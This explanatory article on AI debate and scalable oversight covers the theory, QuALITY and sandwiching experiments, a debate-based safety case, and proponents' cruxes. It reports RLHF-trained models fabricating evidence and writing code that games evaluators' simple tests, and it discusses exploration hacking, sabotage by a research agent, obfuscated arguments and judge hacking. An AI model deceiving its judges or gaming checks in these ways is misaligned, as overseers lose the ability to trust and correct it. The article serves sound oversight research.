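# AI debate and scalable oversight: which experimental results would refute them, and what the results have been

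## What do debate and similar oversight schemes promise, and what would it take to test them?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their human supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which system is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems correct feedback on tasks that their supervisors cannot easily check.

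The need for oversight schemes such as debate comes from the way companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters can't, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

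Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. There are others a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. A system could be trained to point out such flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism must itself be criticised. Debate continues this exchange until the point in dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

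### One debate, step by step

The 2018 paper uses the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Both agents see the question, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further statement that would change the judge's mind, she resigns. Otherwise the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever Bob gains, Alice loses.

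The verdict then serves as the training signal. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version in which the judge reports a confidence level. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Over many debates, reinforcement learning makes the debaters more likely to give the kinds of answers and arguments that win. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and score most of the debates. After training, the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate.

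The full case for an answer is a branching tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows only one path through it. If Alice proposes Alaska and Bob answers with Bali, most of what they could say about either place never comes up. An agent who switches to another branch loses. If Alice drops Alaska in favour of Hawaii, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The hope is that strong players steer towards the other side's weakest point, so that the result on one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go who cannot evaluate a master's moves can still tell which of two masters won by counting the score at the end of the game.

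Debate can produce honesty only if Irving and colleagues' central claim holds, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The assumption that a debater wins more easily with the true answer than with a false one is the truth advantage. It is a crux, a claim that a position depends on, so anyone who finds it false should abandon the position. Training rewards whichever debater persuades the judge, so if false answers are easier to win with, it will produce better liars.

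The truth advantage can hold for one kind of question and fail for another. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds is an empirical question in each setting, and grant that a person could trust debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for hard moral questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) estimates the advantage by having the same language model defend the correct answer in some debates and the incorrect one in others, and comparing how well it does.

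### What the complexity result proves

The theoretical case for debate is a theorem from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

A single adviser can give H a proof to check, which covers NP, the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. If two debaters instead take turns, for a number of turns that may grow polynomially, and both play perfectly, debate can provably decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved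 it.

The lone adviser succeeds on question q if H accepts some statement x, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent can reply, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice needs a statement x that H accepts whatever the reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all", and formulas with polynomially many of these quantifiers can express every problem in PSPACE.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many prime numbers there are up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The judge cannot recount them, so Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it in two, Bob picks again, and after forty halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If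 Alice's counts are all true, Bob has no false count to point to, and he loses.

These complexity arguments assume ideal players and an ideal judge, and Irving and colleagues themselves call them "analogies only". Algorithm H, which stands in for the human judge, never makes a mistake, but people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points to prior beliefs and biases that a capable AI could learn to exploit, a failure that researchers call judge hacking.

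The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know the count for a trillion numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) say in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 framework has limited application because it assumes the honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. Bob also has to know which half is false, but a real debater may face an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

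The theorem also assumes perfect play. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training has converged, and the theorem gives no reason to think that real training gets that far. The theorem therefore cannot show that debate works among people or language models, and no experiment with them could refute it. Such experiments can still test the truth advantage.

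Some similar schemes rely on much the same assumption. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Irving and colleagues think that amplification has about the same theoretical reach as debate, and that it needs lying to be harder than questioning a lie. Another scheme has a model write critiques of an answer for a human evaluator, which is roughly a debate that stops after the first reply. Evidence that people can't tell sound objections from spurious ones would count against all of these schemes.

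### How to make a judge who knows less

An experiment on debate needs questions with known answers, debaters who can find those answers and a judge who cannot. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything one might want to debate. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed showing the debaters something the judge can't see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more".

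"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit, and one argued for the true label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was a small image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false label in advance, the judge chose the true label 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it did so 74.4% of the time. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one, and few real arguments have that restriction.

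Later researchers replaced the picture with a text. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, and they support their arguments with short quotations that software marks as genuine. The alternative is a capability gap, where everyone has the same material but the debaters are better at the skills the question requires, such as reasoning or mathematics. (Sandwiching, a related design, places the model's ability between that of non-experts and that of experts.) Kenton and colleagues argue that research should ideally use capability gaps, because superhuman AI would probably exceed people in logic and creativity as well as in what it has read. Their criticism is fair, because a dispute about a step of reasoning may have no equivalent of the genuine quotation that can settle a dispute about a story.

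The hidden texts usually come from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option questions built to test reading of long documents. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. For one story, the reader has to say why a character called Syme accepts a mission. The right answer is that he expected a reward along the way, and one wrong answer is that he needed to get back to Earth.

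To make sure that skimming would not be enough, Pang and colleagues gave each QuALITY question to five people who had 45 seconds to answer, with the passage on screen for 40 of those seconds. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of these people got wrong but unhurried readers could answer. New readers with the whole text and no time limit scored 93.5% on all of QuALITY and 89.1% on the HARD subset.

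Debate experimenters usually use the HARD questions and keep two answer options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are obscure fiction, the judge can initially do little better than guess. In Michael and colleagues' study, a round of argument could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

A weakness of the dataset is that success depends heavily on getting the right passage in front of the judge. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long-text models that reuses some of the stories, reports that extracting paragraphs from the text is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. In Pang and colleagues' ratings, readers judged that only 26.1% of HARD questions needed a third or more of the passage. Michael and colleagues dropped the questions that one or two sentences could settle, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable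 Oversight for Truthfulness*, who works with the dataset, says that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the entire story, and the judge can ignore them and read it.

### What would count as a test

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One expert argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time to mimic a bad case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use, in which a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

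Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because real models don't deliberately give wrong answers half the time. They also run an "open" version, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and they have the judge answer alone. The judge-only comparison matters most when no information is hidden from the judge, because debate would otherwise look effective even if the judge already knew the answer.

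An experiment tests debate only if it could have come out against debate. Comparing debate with blind guessing is barely a test, because almost any relevant quotation helps a judge who has never seen the story. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges beat chance even with a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time, so beating chance is little evidence that having an opponent helps. Beating consultancy is stronger evidence, because debate could have done no better, or the arguing could have confused the judge and made the results worse.

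Even a good experiment can't test the truth advantage in isolation. To predict that debate will help, an experimenter must also assume that the debaters argue well, that the task suits the format and that the judge pays attention. If debate doesn't help, then the truth advantage or at least one of these auxiliary assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which.

When Michael and colleagues replaced human debaters with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that they may not have prompted it well enough.

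They had some evidence for this explanation, which could otherwise look like an excuse. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much material as the human participants did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

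The explanation also has testable consequences, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos looked for when he asked whether a theory's defenders were learning or merely patching it. If weak debaters were the problem, better AI debaters should produce a gap between debate and consultancy on the same sort of question. If debaters who quote well and lie well still produce no gap, weak debaters can no longer explain the result, and the problem may lie in the task, the judge or the idea that truth has an advantage in debate.

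## What results have proponents said would count against debate?

Proponents of debate have written much more about how it might fail than about which result would make them give it up. Their main statements come from five documents. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote three: the 2018 proposal, a 2019 essay on experiments with human judges, and a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The other two, from late 2023, describe work on debate at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

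### The few explicit statements

"AI safety via debate" (2018) contains the clearest statement of a result that would count against debate. By the end of a debate, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, Irving and colleagues write, "the model is not working". They add that experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. However, the test catches only one kind of failure, because a judge who settles firmly on a lie passes it.

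Irving and colleagues also say that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, since otherwise hard questions would produce confident wrong answers. Experimenters would notice if pleading ignorance always won, but they might not notice if a debater answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

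An audience member at Samuel Bowman's December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, asked whether debaters would learn to hide their mistakes in people's blind spots. Bowman replied that a careful judge would probably stop falling for a fallacy after losing to it, and hearing it explained, several times. But if human reasoning has deep flaws that this can't correct, he said, "then none of this works. We shouldn't rely on it." His answer suggests testing whether judges still make one type of error after repeated correction. He didn't say how much correction to try, so a defender of debate could always ask for more.

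Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, propose testing debate with people in all the roles, because the AI systems of the time could not argue well enough. They write that "a negative result would be important", since it would leave time to try other methods or to slow dangerous development through policy. They think a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect the problem to get harder as AI systems become more capable. They don't say which negative result would be enough to count against debate.

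Irving and Askell also describe a small failure in one of their own informal debates, about theoretical computer science. The layperson present misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. For the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest debater. Changing the format was sensible, but a researcher can blame almost any loss on the format, so it helps to say in advance which losses would count against debate.

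Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic came closer to saying what would count against debate in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, posted in November 2023. His team set criteria that preliminary experiments had to meet before it moved on to reinforcement learning. The model had to argue reasonably for wrong answers as well as right ones, and choosing its most convincing argument from several had to raise its win rate. A judge who read the arguments also had to be more accurate than a "blind" judge who saw only the question and the two answers. The team did not expect the judge who read the arguments to be as accurate as one who had read the passage the question was about.

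These pass marks are specific, but the team was testing whether a model like Claude 2 was good enough for research on debate, so the natural conclusion from a failure would have been that Claude 2 wasn't good enough.

In five documents over seven years, proponents explicitly name only three conditions under which debate fails: judges never settle, pleading ignorance always wins, or people make reasoning errors that no training can remove. Readers have to infer any other results that would count against debate from what proponents assume.

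### What the 2025 safety case assumes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest list of assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the researchers worry that it might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each run. Debate training is supposed to have made the agent honest, which here just means that it gives correct answers.

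For debate to work, training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing strategy. A model could prevent this through exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy so that training never rewards it. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee against exploration hacking but say they don't yet know how to get one. They suggest some checks. In one, developers freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, to beat her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies.

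Good play must also lead to true answers, apart from a small fraction of mistakes. Nobody can check this directly on questions beyond human ability, so Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive procedure, impractical to run, in which a judge rules on every path through the tree of arguments. For their argument to hold, debate must reach nearly the same verdicts with far less work, and those verdicts must be mostly true.

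That requires several further assumptions:

- **Obfuscated arguments must not win.** The exhaustive procedure would expose the hidden flaw, but real debaters can't find it, so the two would reach different verdicts.
- **Step-by-step argument must suit the question.** An expert may know some truths only from long experience and be unable to argue for them. A false claim may also get through if a word changes meaning from one branch of the argument to another.
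- **Judges must not make many systematic errors.** Random errors should wash out during training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case.
- **The answer must be stable.** Small changes in the probabilities that go into the argument must not change the conclusion. The protocol they have in mind returns no answer when this fails, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

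The last two claims in the safety case are about how the company uses the agent. The error rate must not drift upwards during use, which the developers try to ensure by continuing the debate training. The work must also tolerate the errors that remain. Both claims would fail if one wrong action could cause a catastrophe, but that would not be evidence about whether the truthful side wins debates.

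For many of these claims, Buhl and colleagues list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. This is far more systematic than anything in the earlier documents. But a defeater undermines the case that one system is safe, and they hope that better protocols will address many of the gaps. They don't say which defeaters would justify giving up on debate altogether.

### The five cruxes

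Most of these conditions concern five claims that the case for debate depends on: judges do better with debate than without it; the gain does not depend on hiding text from the judge; the gain holds or grows as debaters get stronger; it persists through training; and honest debaters can win with the resources they have.

Debate depends on judges doing better with it than without it. Irving and Askell ask whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The word "winning" matters because an honest debater may beat a clumsy liar but lose to a practised one. In their picture, debate makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, so a judge who does worse after a debate than alone would be evidence against it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about the NYU experiments, measures progress by debate's lead over consultancy.

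Proponents have always treated hiding a text from the judge as a temporary substitute for having debaters who are more capable than the judge. Radhakrishnan also thinks capability gaps are more relevant, but writes that hidden-text experiments are easier to get working and may behave similarly. Bowman's group built GPQA, a set of science questions, partly to get away from hidden stories. People with PhD-level training wrote the questions, and scientists from other fields do poorly on them even after searching the web for half an hour or more. If debate helped only when the judge couldn't see the text, hiding the text would have been a misleading substitute for a gap in ability.

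Debate is meant for supervising systems that argue better than any person, so the gain in judges' accuracy must hold or grow as debaters get stronger. Radhakrishnan measured strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess, and hoped judges would become more accurate as the ratings rose. He saw no strong effect, and thought this was more likely due to the limits of the models at the time than to a problem with debate. A fair test has to strengthen both debaters together. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute.

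Training could undo a gain that appears with untrained debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins. They also say that training the judge along with the debaters would be a particularly bad test, because it requires the true answers that debate is supposed to work without.

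The Anthropic and NYU programme trains its judge on questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan proposes freezing the judge, moving to a new kind of task and training only the debaters there. The judge should then reach reliably good answers in a field where no one has corrected it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates on code and logic, recommends a similar check before anyone uses debate verdicts as training labels on new material. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must verify the criticism instead of trusting it.

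"AI safety via debate" (2018) warns that if arguing for an answer takes more capacity than knowing it, systems trained by debate will be weaker than their rivals, and developers will be less likely to use them. Obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, also threaten honesty, because a dishonest debater can win if the flaw in its argument takes too much computation to find. Buhl and colleagues ask for proof that the debater who checks an argument needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the one who makes it. This requirement is precise but lenient, because a polynomial can still grow far beyond what anyone could pay for.

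In the table, most of the refuting results are inferences from what proponents assume. The last column shows where they said something more definite.

| Crux | Who stated it, and when | What result would refute it | How specific the statement was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges do better with debate than without it | Irving and colleagues, 2018; Irving and Askell, 2019 | With capable debaters, judges are no more accurate than when they decide alone or hear one adviser | Explicit only for judges who never settle, with a way to measure it; the rest is inferred |
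| The gain does not depend on hidden text | Radhakrishnan, 2023 | The gain disappears when the judge can see everything, although the debaters are clearly better at the task | Inferred from plans for experiments with a capability gap |
| It holds or grows as debaters get stronger | Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Judges become less accurate as both debaters become more persuasive | A stated hope, with no commitment if it failed |
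| It survives training | Irving and colleagues, 2018; Bowman, 2023; Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | Trained debaters win more and more often with false answers, and correcting the judge does not help | Explicit in Bowman's talk for errors that judges cannot unlearn; the rest is inferred |
| Honest debaters can win at a cost they can afford | Irving and colleagues, 2018; Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | On an important class of questions, liars can make arguments whose flaws honest debaters cannot afford to find | A mathematical condition in 2025, but not stated as a reason to give up debate |

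### Why none of them comes with a number

Irving and colleagues suppose that debate works once judges are good enough, but they don't say where that threshold is. Irving and Askell say nobody knows whether people are above or below it. They call the idea of a threshold an intuition, and add that the threshold might vary widely from question to question.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the system is for. In the safety case, the developers would compare the number of errors they expect in one run with the number of bad actions that sabotage would take, assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs 20 bad ones to ruin a project. At an error rate of 1%, it would make about 10 errors, which is usually too few, but at 3% it would make about 30. If a single bad action were enough, even 0.1% would be too high. Buhl and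 colleagues list the question of what counts as "low enough" among their defeaters and leave it open.

Accuracy is also the wrong thing to set a threshold on if judges make different kinds of errors. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time, but one makes random slips and the other falls for the same statistical fallacy whenever it comes up. Debaters can't learn much from the random slips, but they will learn in training to use the fallacy at every opportunity. The second judge's accuracy could then fall far below 90%, and nobody could have predicted that from the original score.

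Irving and Askell doubt that an absolute measure of how well debate works on a simple task would carry over to advanced AI. They are more hopeful that comparisons would, such as a finding that one debate format is reliably better than another.

These are good reasons not to announce a universal pass mark, but a team could still set one for a particular experiment. Before collecting data, it could predict that debate will beat consultancy by at least five percentage points on a given set of questions with given debaters, and say what it will conclude if that doesn't happen. Even if the prediction were wrong about superhuman AI, it would be useful because it would stop the team from deciding afterwards that the result didn't matter.

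### Refuting debate and failing to show that it is safe

For a given judge and question, debate works if some honest strategy h beats every lying strategy l (∃h ∀l, in the notation of the complexity theorem). An experiment tries only a few strategies of each kind. Whichever side wins, the other might have won with a better strategy, so a single experiment can't prove or refute the claim.

For someone deciding whether to use debate, overlooking a good lie is more dangerous than overlooking a good honest reply, because it means trusting a system that deceives its supervisors rather than giving up a method that would have worked. Irving and Askell therefore worry mainly about experiments that make a method appear to work when it doesn't.

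A developer can therefore have good reason not to rely on debate even though nobody has refuted it. For example, truth might have a large advantage in debate, but the safety case is still incomplete because it lacks a guarantee against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

Null results also need careful interpretation. Irving has written in a forum comment that experiments since the original paper have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, their failure to find such arguments is no evidence that honest debaters can win with a feasible amount of computation. A tie between debate and consultancy is also not strong evidence against debate unless the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

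Bowman's stated aim is that people can trust any answer debate gives, and he accepts that many debates may end undecided. A judge who finds one side more impressive but not fully convincing should stay at 50-50. By this standard, confident wrong verdicts count heavily against debate, while undecided ones only make it less useful. An experiment that forces every judge to choose and reports only a single accuracy figure doesn't separate confident errors from wrong guesses by undecided judges.

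A theoretical result could count against debate more decisively than any single experiment. A proof that exposing some lies requires an unrealistic amount of computing power would apply to every honest debater, including future ones.

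## Can non-experts with an AI assistant outdo both the assistant and themselves alone?

Debate and similar schemes assume that people can use an AI system's help to judge answers they couldn't judge alone, even when the system is often wrong. Researchers can test this without staging a debate by giving people hard questions and an unreliable assistant, then checking whether the two together do better than either alone.

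### A model between two groups of people

Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her main example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it answered much as a random internet user would. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had got it.

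Her answer was sandwiching, which uses a model whose skill at a task falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who are worse at the task than the model, supervise it, and experts, who are better, check how well the non-experts did. In one of her examples, people who can't program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In another, people who speak only English or only French would supervise a model that translates between the two.

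The model must be better than the non-experts, or they could check its work unaided, but no better than the experts, or nobody could tell whether the non-experts had succeeded. The experts must also stay out of the training, and Cotra agreed with a reader of the post that it should use no data from them. She hoped that a method developed without their help would keep working once models surpassed the experts too.

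One reader was pessimistic because people have faced a similar problem for centuries. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, only the owner knows what it should achieve and only the lawyer knows the law. The reader expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract than an ordinary owner working with a lawyer. Cotra conceded that her projects weren't designed to expose a model that behaves well in training and causes harm later.

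### The 2022 experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, ran the first sandwiching experiment, a simplified one, for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY is a reading test that debate researchers also use. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, but reading one of the stories properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the time limit made ordinary readers non-experts.

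The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured working alone. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it had gone wrong.

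Participants oversaw the model only by chatting with it, which Bowman and colleagues call a trivial baseline, but they found some good ways to do it. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking the question itself, and some asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the chat between options. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story.

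| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

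People with the assistant beat both unaided people and the model alone on both MMLU and QuALITY. Assistance closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, or (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), and about 63% on QuALITY. People with the assistant closed only about 40% of the gap between the model with its best prompt and experts on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY. Combining votes helped more on QuALITY, where assistance closed 83% of the gap between unaided groups and experts, compared with 50% on MMLU.

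These percentages are rough. No experts took part, and the 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at what a committee of specialists would score. With only 100 questions, a score near 75% could have a standard error of about four points. The ten-point lead over the model is probably real, but it could easily be five points or fifteen.

Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five because they performed too well. Working alone, these two people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, better than the pooled votes of the four remaining participants with the model's help. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires supervisors who are worse than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions also make it harder to see when assistance fails to help.

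### Could this experiment have counted against oversight?

The result would have counted against oversight if people working with the assistant had done no better than the assistant alone. This could easily have happened, because people who trusted the assistant too much would have copied its mistakes and ended up with its score. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and others in which an AI system's explanations made people trust it too much and hurt the team's performance.

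If the experiment had failed, though, a supporter of debate could easily have explained it away by saying that a better method would succeed, since plain chat is about the simplest oversight method. The experiment mainly tested whether tasks suitable for sandwiching exist and whether people can get useful help on them. For debate, it is mainly useful as a baseline that a more elaborate method should beat.

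The pair's lead over the model may also owe less to human judgment than it seems. A short program could ask about each option separately and restart in between, as the participants did. Bowman and colleagues think the participants' tricks point towards automatic ways of getting better answers from the model. If such a program had scored 75% on MMLU, the people would have contributed only a better way of asking.

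More importantly, nobody had trained the assistant to mislead. It made many mistakes, but its training hadn't rewarded mistakes that these participants would miss. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate would be a harder test, because a debater defending a false answer has an incentive to find the most convincing case for it.

The participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This probably didn't raise their scores much, since their accuracy with the assistant improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it spared them a hard part of real oversight, which is deciding whether a method is reliable when nobody can tell you the answers.

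Even under these favourable conditions, assisted participants were sometimes confidently wrong. Their combined votes reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the MMLU questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY, about 11 of 89 such answers were wrong. Plain chat fell far short of the standard of trust that Bowman later set for debate.

### What happens when training rewards convincing people

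The model in the 2022 experiment stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when training rewards a model for winning human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Bowman also co-wrote, studied this.

Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF. On QuALITY, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests. The 35 QuALITY evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. No evaluator knew which version of the model had produced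 an output.

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues used two kinds of training reward. One came from a model that predicted how people would judge arguments about these stories, and the other from a model of users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a model to predict them. Evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the language model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

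| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, predicted judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row of the table, evaluators' accuracy fell below the 50% they would get by guessing between the two options, even though they had the story in front of them.

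The evaluators kept trying after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after it, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the model's errors had become harder to spot. Before RLHF, it sometimes argued for one answer and then started defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up evidence that people found more convincing, including statistics. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The model's pre-RLHF attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the evaluator's first check.

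Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the other models misled people because of their reward, and that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model deceptive.

The programming result is the least natural of the three, because the researchers built the reward around a shortcut they already knew their evaluators took. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. The evaluators could only read a single argument or program. They couldn't question the model as Bowman's participants could, and no opponent pointed out its mistakes.

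The study therefore measures the problem that debate is supposed to solve, and is not a failed test of oversight. But it shows why the 2022 accuracy figures may not hold up in training. If Anthropic had rewarded its assistant whenever participants accepted its answers, the assistant could have learned which false claims they tended to believe. A tougher sandwiching experiment would train the model on the non-experts' verdicts and then measure the non-experts' accuracy again. If their accuracy fell towards that of unaided people, the oversight method would have failed in the situation it was designed for.

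Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through RLHF. This raises a problem for debate experiments, which usually tell a model to defend the wrong answer. A judge who can catch that kind of deception may not be able to catch the kind that training produces by accident.

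### Do model-written critiques help people find mistakes?

Two OpenAI studies gave evaluators a list of possible flaws instead of a chatbot. In both, the answer key came from mistakes people had planted rather than from a group of experts.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to write summaries containing a hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The share of valid criticisms was about the same in both groups (73% without help, 71% with it), which suggests that people weren't accepting every suggestion.

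Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes recognise that an answer was bad without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and they saw no clear sign that this gap was closing as models got larger. This result is less encouraging for debate, because a judge can't do much with an objection that a debater is unable to state.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on computer code. They trained it with RLHF on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

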